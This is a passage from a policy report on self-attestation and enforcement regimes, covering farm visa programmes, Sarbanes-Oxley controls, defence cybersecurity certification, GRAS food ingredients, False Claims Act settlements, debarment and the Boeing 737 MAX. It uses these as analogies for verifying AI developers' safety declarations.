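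Before approving an application, officials could examine the employer's past advertisements and reasons for rejecting applicants, but not whether it would later pay the promised wage. A commenter on the 2012 rule made this point, and later experience with farm work supports it. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Can Improve Its Management of the H-2A Program* (2025) quotes officials as saying that the programme, which requires prior certification, still relies on employers to attest that they will abide by its terms.

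Officials rarely checked those promises. Between January 2022 and March 2023 the department certified 29,203 applications for farm workers and carried out 33 audits, or one for every 885. The Inspector General reviewed six of the audits and found that in five the employer hadn't provided enough evidence that workers received their wages and travel expenses. One employer claimed to have reimbursed all 17 of its workers the same amount for transport and temporary housing, although they had started on different dates. The department told that employer it would take no further action.

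Similarly, a reviewer who examined an AI model before release could check whether the developer had run the tests in its safety framework, but not whether it would monitor misuse in the following months or keep the safeguards switched on. Checking those promises would still require later audits.

Officials could debar employers in the seasonal programmes but rarely did. The Department of Labor began 493 H-2B audits in fiscal year 2018, covering 7 per cent of employers with approved applications. Its audits that year led to three debarments, about one for every 2,300 employers. The debarment letters that GAO reviewed all cited a failure to hand over documents. *DOL's Foreign Labor Debarment* (2020), from the department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the department needed to improve the process to hold violators accountable. Another branch of the department can also debar employers,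 so the full risk was somewhat higher, though still low.

Targeted checks of farm employers found more violations than random ones, as they did among Gujarat's factories. The department found violations in 21 per cent of randomly chosen visits and in 67 per cent of visits that it directed itself, according to an Inspector General's report that the Center for Immigration Studies' *DoL IGs Report Devastating Critique Foreign Worker Programs* summarises. GAO found that 84 per cent of all the department's investigations of farm employers from 2018 to 2023 turned up a violation, but officials investigate where they expect trouble. Of these figures, only the one from random visits gives an idea of how common violations are.

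The permanent programme kept attestation. The Insightful Immigration Blog (2014), written by immigration lawyers, calls it "primarily attestation-based", with audits and supervised recruitment as controls. It has also attracted fraud. The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, cites the Inspector General's example of a Virginia lawyer who filed fraudulent applications for about $7,500 each, or about $65,000 if the lawyer also had to arrange a fake employer. Officials have even less power to object to applications for H-1B visas, which mostly go to skilled workers. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) notes that the department can reject only incomplete or obviously inaccurate applications, so a complete application with plausible false statements passes.

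Failures in these programmes are easier to see than most failures in AI. A worker knows what wage the employer paid, and a rejected applicant may know that the reason given was false. Many have good reasons to stay silent, since a seasonal worker's visa depends on the employer, but somebody outside management has seen the breach. If an AI developer skips a test, only the team that should have run it may know. The high failure rates in the H-2B audits are therefore discouraging, although a small landscaping firm is much less able than a frontier developer to follow 170 rules.

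### Companies that vouch for their own accounting controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also make it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls and report whether they work. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to examine the controls and attest to them.

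In July 2010 Congress exempted companies with a public float (the value of the shares that outside investors can trade) of less than $75 million from the second requirement, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Exempt companies must still have their accounts audited, but they don't need an outside opinion on their controls. They therefore work under attestation alone and other companies under attestation plus audit, though all make the same declaration.

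This declaration is unusually similar to a developer's claim that it followed its safety framework. In both cases, managers state that people inside the company followed certain procedures, and outsiders can't see whether they did.

Managers seem to miss many weaknesses when they check their own companies' controls. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, studied weaknesses that companies had not fixed by the end of the year. Auditors had detected about three quarters of them, usually by testing the controls, although managers were legally required to look for them too.

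The figure probably understates how well managers can find weaknesses. It leaves out those they found early and fixed, and a manager who expects an audit may leave some of the searching to the auditor. Even so, a company without an auditor would have to become much better at finding its own weaknesses to make up the difference.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the effects of exempting companies from auditor attestation of their internal controls. They compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt firms from 2003 to 2014 (Free Writings & Perspectives, *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs*, 2018) and estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked. They left the weaknesses unfixed, which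 lowered their operating performance by an estimated total of $719 million. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

The two costs shouldn't be added together, because the lost performance made companies poorer, while the delay mostly moved losses from investors who sold early to those who bought at too high a price. Even so, the lost performance alone was almost twice the savings. The estimate depends on a judgement about which exempt companies had hidden weaknesses, since no auditor had examined their controls.

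Other research is more favourable to self-reporting. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared listed companies with market values below $150 million. After the smallest of them had to start reporting on their own controls, the likelihood of material misstatements in their accounts fell by more than it did at slightly larger companies, which also had auditors' attestations. This suggests that requiring managers to check their controls and sign a report does some good even without an auditor's attestation. However, the larger companies had been under Section 404 since 2004, so they may already have made the easy improvements.

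Cost was the main argument for the exemption. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd-Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies paid proportionately more to have their controls audited, even after regulators revised the auditing standard to make it easier to adapt to company size. They cautioned that this didn't prove the costs exceeded the benefits. Cost is a weaker argument for exempting frontier developers from audits, since the American state laws apply their main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

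The results may also reflect other events in the same years, including the change of auditing standard and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which hit small companies hard. Comparing exempt and non-exempt companies in the same year reduces this problem, but only if the crisis affected both groups alike.

Auditors also make mistakes. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reopen a selection of audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They concluded that it hadn't in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26 and 20 per cent. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. But the failure rate among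 inspected audits is high even though accounting has trained auditors, detailed standards and decades of practice. AI auditing has none of these yet, so a government that relied on it would need its own inspectors with the power to reopen AI auditors' files.

False accounts are also easier to discover eventually than false safety declarations. A company that reports money it doesn't have will eventually fail to pay someone. Auditors' reports on controls can speed up the discovery. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes a study that found these reports gave early warning of fraud. Ge and colleagues could estimate the cost of hidden weaknesses in controls because the weaknesses later affected profits and share prices. If an AI developer neglected its safeguards against biological weapons, its profits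 would probably not change until a disaster happened.

### Defence contractors that score their own cybersecurity

Defence contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapons parts. Since the end of 2017 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has required many of them to protect this information with 110 security controls from a federal standard. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. From late 2020 contractors also had to submit a score, which starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each missing control.

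Outside checks cast doubt on the contractors' own statements. In 2019 the department's Inspector General examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the controls, including basic ones such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The government has since settled with several contractors under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, for overstating their cybersecurity.

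The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes its three levels. Contractors at Level 1 handle the least sensitive information and assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 controls, and the contractor either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor, depending on how sensitive the contract is. Level 3 adds further controls, and the government's own assessors assess compliance.

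The programme contained all three regimes, with stricter ones for riskier work. A contractor that needed an outside certificate could not have won the contract without one, which amounts to pre-approval for the most sensitive work. This is a reasonable model for AI. A state could accept a developer's signed declaration for ordinary models and require an outside assessment for those that might help with weapons.

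The department planned to introduce the levels in stages. Some contracts required self-assessments from 10 November 2025. Outside certification was due on 10 November 2026, and government assessments in November 2027. According to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation*, companies in the first stage assessed themselves and affirmed that they met the requirements, and contractors had spent years preparing for the second stage.

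In July 2026, four months before the second stage was due to begin, the department suspended outside certification. Officials drafting contracts may now ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and may not require outside or government assessments, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The suspension was still in force when the security company SecurityMetrics updated *CMMC Phase II Under Review* (2026) on 28 August, and the contractors' other duties hadn't changed.

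The stage that would have required outside certificates never began, so nobody can compare contractors' security before and after it. Moving from self-attestation to outside checks can be hard, even when the customer is the Pentagon and has evidence that self-attestations are unreliable. Contractors that paid early for a certificate now compete for contracts that can't require one, so contractors may decide to wait next time. Illinois's audits of AI developers don't begin until 2028, so developers could also decide to wait.

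For ordinary software, the federal government went further and stopped requiring even a declaration. In 2022, after hackers had used a supplier's software to break into several agencies, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they had developed it securely. A company officer signed a standard form, and usually nobody outside the company checked the answers. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers.

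Under these two decisions, a defence contractor must still state a score that a later investigator can prove false, but a software maker may no longer have to state anything. The False Claims Act settlements show that prosecutors can use even an unchecked declaration. A government that dropped AI safety declarations because nobody verified them would lose that option.

Of the four cases, only cybersecurity has failures about as hard to see as those in AI. A spy who copies a drawing leaves the original in place, and the theft may be discovered years later or never. But an assessor can check many of the 110 controls directly, for instance by trying to log in without a second proof of identity, and the list of controls is the same for every company. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, write their own safety frameworks, and there is no agreed list of the safeguards that would stop a model from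 helping with a biological weapon.

### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

A company that wants to add a new substance to American food normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) among qualified experts. Congress probably had ingredients like salt and vinegar in mind, but companies can decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. Since the late 1990s, they have been able to send the agency a voluntary notice explaining their reasoning.

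This regime is weaker than any of the others because the declaration can stay secret. Officials can't audit a random sample of ingredients if they don't have a list of them. The voluntary notices don't make up for this, since a company with doubtful evidence has good reason not to send one. The company also chooses between pre-approval and attestation, so the ingredients that most need a review may be the least likely to get it.

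In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending self-declaration, saying it let companies introduce ingredients without notifying the agency or the public. The rule the FDA proposed in August 2026 keeps self-declaration but makes notices mandatory, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, described it as closing a decades-old information gap while "respecting the limitation to our authority", according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026).

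Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) points out that a company could still sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it. For ingredients already on sale, companies could at first send a short report without the supporting safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026) says that this option would stay open for a year after the rule took effect, and that the FDA could later demand full notices. The FDA would therefore learn which ingredients are in food well before it saw the evidence that they are safe.

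The proposal would make the rules for food ingredients roughly match those California's AI law, SB 53, already sets for AI developers. Companies would generally have to disclose their safety declarations but could sell without waiting for a review. If SB 53 had followed the existing food rules, a developer could have decided privately that its model was safe and kept its reasons secret.

Even this modest step is uncertain. The FDA used to argue that mandatory notices would take too many resources, and Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) expects commenters to question the agency's capacity and legal authority. Public comments close on 9 December 2026. Companies would have to comply 20 months after the final rule is published, so a rule published on 1 January 2027 would bind them from about September 2028. Congress is also considering reform bills, according to JD Supra's *A New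 Recipe for GRAS?*.

No change has yet taken effect, so there are no before-and-after results to compare. If the FDA finishes the rule, the first notices will at least show how many ingredients companies had declared safe without telling anyone. That would help researchers learn whether the secret declarations were worse than those companies submitted voluntarily, which nobody can study now.

Food safety failures vary in how visible they are. In 2022 hundreds of Americans fell ill soon after eating a frozen lentil dish, and their complaints led investigators to suspect tara flour, an unusual ingredient. Artificial trans fats stayed in food for decades before the FDA decided in 2015 that their main source was not generally recognized as safe. Trans fats cause heart disease, which is so common that no doctor could tell which patients had it because of their diet, so researchers needed large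 studies to find the connection. If weak safeguards let an AI model make ordinary cyberattacks a little more frequent, the harm would be similarly hard to trace, because victims would notice the attacks but could not tell which ones the model had made possible.

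## Enforcement records: fines, whistleblowers and exclusion

The False Claims Act settlements with defence contractors are part of a much longer enforcement record, which shows who discovered a false declaration, how long the discovery took and what the false declaration cost the firm. It also shows that the government seldom excludes large companies.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because profiteers were cheating the government during the Civil War, according to the business school Chicago Booth. It covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or knowingly uses a false statement to get a claim paid. A contractor that promises certain safeguards, doesn't install them and sends an invoice anyway can be liable even if it does the rest of the job well. It can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each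 false claim.

Tillipman (2026), a law lecturer, told a House of Representatives committee in *Common Schemes, Real Harm* that the legal meaning of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes or negligence. A company that signs a declaration without checking anything could therefore be liable. California's SB 53 is stricter because it excuses only reasonable mistakes.

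An insider who knows of a false claim can hire a lawyer and sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department then decides whether to join the case. If the suit recovers money, the insider usually receives 15 to 25 per cent when the department joins and 25 to 30 per cent when it doesn't, according to Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record total and a record 1,297 new whistleblower suits. The total includes judgments that the government hasn't collected, though, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen that is under appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

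Leder-Luis obtained records of 5,967 completed whistleblower cases. Only 35.7 per cent of the health care cases recovered any money, and the median health care case lasted 2.6 years. In his model, an insider sues only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the insider's share and the expected recovery, exceeds the cost of suing.

That condition suggests that few insiders would sue under SB 53, even if California offered them a share of the fines. An insider who could claim 20 per cent of a $1 million fine and had a 35.7 per cent chance of winning would have an expected reward of about $71,000. Leder-Luis cites an estimate that a typical professional malpractice lawsuit costs more than that, about $122,000.

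The False Claims Act could apply to an AI developer that sold a model to a federal agency under a contract requiring certain safeguards, but damages would be hard to calculate. If the model did the agency's office work perfectly but had weak biological-weapon safeguards, lawyers would have to argue about how much less it was worth. The act would not cover a false declaration unconnected to a federal payment.

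### Contractors that overstated their cybersecurity

The Justice Department announced at least seven settlements over false cybersecurity claims in 2025, totaling about $51 million, according to Bloomberg Government. In one, Health Net Federal Services and its parent company paid over $11.25 million to settle allegations of false certifications on a contract to run health benefits for military families, according to whistleblower.law's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*.

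The table lists four settlements from 2024 to 2026 and how the government learned of each problem.

| Contractor | Settled | Amount | Source of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | A lawsuit by a former chief information officer of one of its laboratories |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A lawsuit by its head of security |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | A lawsuit by two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team |
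| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | An assessment by government inspectors |

MORSECORP's case is the best documented because the company admitted the facts. In January 2021 it reported a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from -203 to 110, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its real score was -142. It corrected the figure 11 months later, only after receiving a subpoena. The whistleblower, who received $851,000, was the company's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

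MORSECORP's consultant found that its score was false but told only the company. An employee's lawsuit brought that score to an end. External auditors under the White House Accord will be in a similar position to the consultant, because they report to the developer's own board.

The government alleged that Georgia Tech's score of 98 described a "fictitious" computer environment and didn't apply to any system that would hold defence information, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The $875,000 settlement did not determine liability. It was much smaller than expected, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025), and the two whistleblowers shared $201,250 three years after filing their suit.

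The defense contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors scored it at -170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* doesn't mention a whistleblower, so the false declaration might have gone undetected if the government had relied only on insiders to report it. LOGZONE settled without a finding of liability.

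Three of the four cases came from people who worked in security. They could see that the score was wrong and could prove it using a standard list of controls. A frontier developer's staff could similarly prove that a required test never took place, but would find it harder to prove that the safeguards were too weak.

Liability can also outlast a change of ownership. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a company that bought a contractor's cybersecurity business and inherited its liability. This gives buyers a reason to examine old declarations, which could be useful if AI developers merge.

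### Do whistleblower suits deter other firms?

A settlement's effect on other firms may matter more than the penalty on the firm that settles. Leder-Luis studied this effect in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Medicare pays hospitals and doctors largely on the basis of their own reports, so it has the same basic problem as a regulator that accepts developers' declarations.

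He chose four kinds of alleged fraud that had led to large settlements. For each, he compared Medicare's spending after the first lawsuit with an estimate of what it would have spent without the lawsuit. He based the estimate on other kinds of spending, or on spending at other hospitals, that had followed a similar path, in some cases during different years.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
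|---|---|---|
| Manipulating extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Admitting patients to hospital unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Admitting patients for a spinal procedure that needed no hospital stay | $214 million | $281 million |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | None (spending rose by $42 million) |

The settlements totalled $1.9 billion and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion. More than 90 per cent of that saving came from cases about extra payments for costly patients. The other three kinds of case saved about $1.5 billion, roughly one and a half times their settlements.

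Even the largest saving may not be entirely due to lawsuits. Medicare tightened the formula for those extra payments in 2003, soon after the first suit, and the new formula would have cut spending anyway. The suit may have helped bring about the change, but that is different from deterring hospitals from making dishonest claims.

The estimated savings also depend on what would have happened without the suits. They total $5.56 billion if spending would have stayed at its earlier level, and $27.6 billion under another of Leder-Luis's methods. *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expresses doubts about how he matches spending from different years but accepts his conclusion because the gains are so large relative to the cost. Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all health care whistleblower suits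 in 2018.

More recent research supports the result for unnecessary hospital admissions. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) uses differences in when hospitals were sued to estimate the effect of the lawsuits. It finds that the lawsuits cut admission rates from emergency departments by 3.6 percentage points without increasing deaths, and saved $1.3 billion over five years.

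These studies measure the effect of particular lawsuits, most of them large, and not how much fraud the act prevents simply by existing, which would probably be a better guide to what whistleblower rewards could do in AI. They also concern firms that submit thousands of similar bills, so a drop in false billing is visible in the data, whereas a regulator could not see a similar drop in false safety declarations.

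### Where lawsuits failed and pre-approval worked

Whistleblower suits and prosecutions did much less to stop unnecessary ambulance rides. Medicare pays for ambulances to take kidney patients to dialysis only if no other transport is safe for them. From 2003 to 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides, many for patients who didn't qualify, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025).

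The government brought criminal cases against ambulance operators, and whistleblowers or the Justice Department filed civil ones. Then, in 2014, Medicare began to require companies in some places to submit proof of a patient's medical need before it would pay for repeated rides. Researchers compared places that adopted the rule at different times.

Rides fell by 68 per cent as soon as the rule took effect, and stayed down. Lawsuits had a much smaller effect, particularly on companies that weren't defendants. The researchers found no sign that the rule harmed patients, and estimated that it would have saved $4.8 billion if Medicare had introduced it in 2003.

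Eliason and colleagues say lawsuits failed because ambulance companies were unlikely to get caught, and those that were caught couldn't pay enough to make the threat serious. Neither problem mattered much under pre-approval, because a company without the right documents couldn't collect the money.

A large frontier developer can pay far more than an ambulance company, but the low chance of detection could well apply to both. Pre-approval also worked for ambulances because an official could easily judge from a patient's records whether that person could sit in a wheelchair. Nobody can yet judge a model's biological-weapon safeguards as easily, so the 68 per cent figure can't be used to predict what pre-approval would achieve in AI.

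### What one press release is worth

Publicity can also deter firms, and it costs very little. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers press releases about workplaces with serious violations, according to Duke University.

OSHA used a cutoff to decide which violations to publicise. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened around workplaces just above the cutoff with what happened around those just below it, since the two groups were probably much alike. After a press release, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance.

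Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who read the local paper and could demand better conditions or leave. AI developers also depend on skilled staff who could work elsewhere, so a developer publicly found to have lied about safety might lose employees as well as customers.

The figure of 210 probably doesn't apply to frontier AI developers, however. A press release in one town could reach dozens of employers that had never thought about OSHA, while frontier developers are few and already watch one another closely. OSHA's inspectors also had to find each violation before the agency could publicize it, and other employers knew inspectors could find theirs.

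### How exclusion works

In federal contracting, an official can suspend a company immediately on adequate evidence of misconduct, or debar it for a fixed period after a fuller process. Either decision applies to new contracts across the whole government. The system is meant to protect the government from unreliable partners, and the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress* stresses that it isn't a punishment. A company that has fixed its problems can argue that excluding it is no longer necessary.

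Exclusion is a weaker deterrent because a company caught lying may avoid it by dismissing the managers responsible, hiring an outside monitor and promising to reform. In fiscal year 2023, federal agencies issued 423 suspensions and 1,009 debarments, some of them against the same people or firms, and made 47 agreements in place of exclusion.

The number of exclusions seems to have fallen since. In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins and Nguyen (2025), two lawyers who used to run exclusion programmes, called the total for a group of agencies in fiscal year 2025 "shockingly low". Small American firms were excluded far more often than large ones, although the lawyers had to estimate firms' sizes.

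Suggested explanations for a low number of debarments include staff cuts and better behaviour by contractors. Agencies also increasingly talk to companies before taking formal action, and companies often improve their compliance programmes to avoid exclusion. If so, a low number could partly mean that the threat of exclusion works. The public can't easily tell, because an informal warning leaves much less of a record than a debarment.

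The health department's Inspector General can bar people and companies from Medicare, Medicaid (which covers people on low incomes) and other federal health programmes. Exclusion is mandatory after some criminal convictions, but it can also happen without a conviction. Tillipman reports 1,336 exclusions in fiscal year 2025. Instead of being excluded, companies that settle often sign a corporate integrity agreement, which commits them to years of extra compliance work.

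Employers of foreign workers can be debarred, usually for one to five years, but few are. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General counted debarments from fiscal years 2015 to 2018. In the H-1B programme for skilled workers, investigators found violations in 649 cases, 38 of which led to debarment. For farm workers, 3,140 audits led to 57 debarments, and for other seasonal workers, 1,354 audits led to 22.

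One reason is that the department can hardly ever open an H-1B investigation without a complaint. About 95 per cent of investigations began with a complaint from someone the employer had harmed, usually a former employee. Current employees rarely complain, partly because they would have to leave the country if the government debarred their employer.

AI developers' employees could face a milder version of this problem. Many own shares in the company, so excluding it could also wipe out much of their savings. A large reward might make up for this, but the state AI laws don't offer one.

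Time limits also protect violators. GAO found that about half of the Labor Department's investigations took longer than the two-year limit for debarring an employer. A similar limit in an AI law would favour companies whose false declarations were hardest to detect.

### Pfizer and the subsidiary that took the blame

Large companies have another advantage because excluding them can hurt other people. In September 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in the Justice Department's history. The case was mainly about promoting medicines, including the painkiller Bextra, for unapproved uses.

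A conviction for a serious health care crime would have barred Pfizer from Medicare and Medicaid. Patients could have lost access to its medicines, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong might have lost their jobs. CNN reported in 2010 that prosecutors therefore accepted a guilty plea from a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., which had never sold a drug. The subsidiary, which had already pleaded guilty in an earlier kickback case, was excluded from the programs, while Pfizer continued selling to the government.

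The settlement was large, but it was less than 5 per cent of Pfizer's revenue that year. Pfizer also signed an integrity agreement. Other drug companies could reasonably have concluded that the government would fine them but not exclude them.

An AI law could try to close this loophole by excluding the company that trained the model, together with its parent and affiliates. That would stop a shell company from taking the blame. But it would also make each exclusion more disruptive, so officials would be even more reluctant to impose one.

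### Could the government exclude an AI developer?

In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave agencies that depended on them, including the Pentagon, six months to switch. He did so during a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military uses of its models. The same dispute led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk.

This is good evidence that the government can threaten a major developer. Several rivals sold similar models, so officials could expect to replace Anthropic, though the six-month delay suggests this was difficult. The supply chain label went further than an ordinary debarment because it bound defence contractors too.

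The threat of exclusion would be less credible if one developer had a much better model than the others, or if an audit found the same breach at several developers. Excluding all of them might leave agencies with weaker tools for defending their own networks. If a developer expected the government to carry out its threat only one time in ten, the chance of detection needed to deter it in the earlier $500 million example would rise from 4 to 40 per cent.

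Relations with Anthropic also changed quickly. In June the administration restricted some of its models, and in September the company's leader signed the White House Accord alongside the president. Other developers may conclude that exclusion depends more on politics than on whether a company's safety declarations are true. Robbins and Nguyen note that governments have long used debarment as a tool of public policy. But a company has less to gain from telling the truth if it could be excluded anyway for other reasons.

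A narrower sanction than full exclusion might be easier to use. The government could stop buying one model, or bar a developer from sensitive contracts until an outside examiner confirmed that it had fixed the breach. The developer would lose less money, but it would have more reason to believe the threat.

### Breaches that nobody found

These records include only breaches that somebody found, so changes in them are hard to interpret. A rise in whistleblower suits from 980 to 1,297 in a year could mean that fraud became more common, that more insiders came forward, or that lawyers became more willing to take weak cases.

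Research on deterrence has the same problem. Johnson explains in the appendix to his study that researchers can observe a workplace's compliance only if OSHA inspects it, and that a press release might itself change which workplaces OSHA inspects. He had to account for this before comparing workplaces. Berger and Lee describe a different difficulty in studying the rewards that Congress introduced in 2010 for people who report securities fraud. The programme applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group.

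Medicare gives some idea of how much enforcement might miss. GAO estimated that traditional Medicare made $48 billion of improper payments in 2017, while whistleblower suits of all kinds recovered $2.1 billion for the government in fiscal year 2018. The comparison is rough because many improper payments are paperwork errors and the estimate leaves out some fraud. But Medicare can at least review a sample of bills and ask for the medical records behind them.

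Nobody has a similar estimate for AI safety declarations. If California fined no developers under SB 53 for five years, that could mean either that every declaration was true or that nobody could prove any were false.

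## Case histories: certified products and firms that failed

Official inquiries and court cases sometimes show how a false declaration got past the people who were supposed to check it, while enforcement records seldom do more than count breaches. Four well-documented failures involved a Boeing airliner, a French brand of breast implant, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Facebook's privacy controls. All four companies were subject to checks beyond their own declarations. The airliner, the implants and the cars needed official approval or a certificate before sale, and an outside firm assessed Facebook every two years.

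### The Boeing 737 MAX

An American aircraft maker can't sell a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has limited staff, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the makers' own employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives, and in this role they were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

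The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. FAA engineers would have examined MCAS more closely if the agency had treated it as a new, safety-critical system.

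In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They noted in their minutes that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

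Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

The FAA's penalties were much smaller. In 2015 Boeing settled several FAA enforcement cases, including some in which authorised representatives had put Boeing's interests first. It paid $12 million and could have owed another $24 million if it broke the agreement. If Boeing expected no other costs, hiding a problem to avoid the discount would have been profitable even if it was certain to pay all $36 million. The committee can't show that any particular employee reasoned this way.

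Some authorised representatives knew of evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so. In 2016 a concern about what MCAS would do if the sensor gave false readings was also not reported outside the company. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

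Also in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Hours after managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the change until after the first crash. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on his engineers, and an executive who signs an AI safety declaration may have to do the same.

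The clearest false declaration concerned a different part of the plane, an alert in the approved design that would tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert didn't work on most of the planes. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering planes without telling the FAA or the airlines. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, received a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Ordinary flights wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the sensors normally agree.

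In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA each sent airlines a warning that didn't mention MCAS. Boeing named it a few days later, after airlines asked for more information. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The first crash, though highly visible, had not led regulators to ground the plane.

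The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Boeing disputed parts of it. Boeing said it had told the FAA about MCAS many times and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing hadn't hidden MCAS from regulators, but found that it had concealed the software's existence from the pilots who flew the MAX. The committee also accepted that the representatives broke no rules in some of the cases where they stayed silent.

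The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether they had followed the process could therefore have given a favourable opinion.

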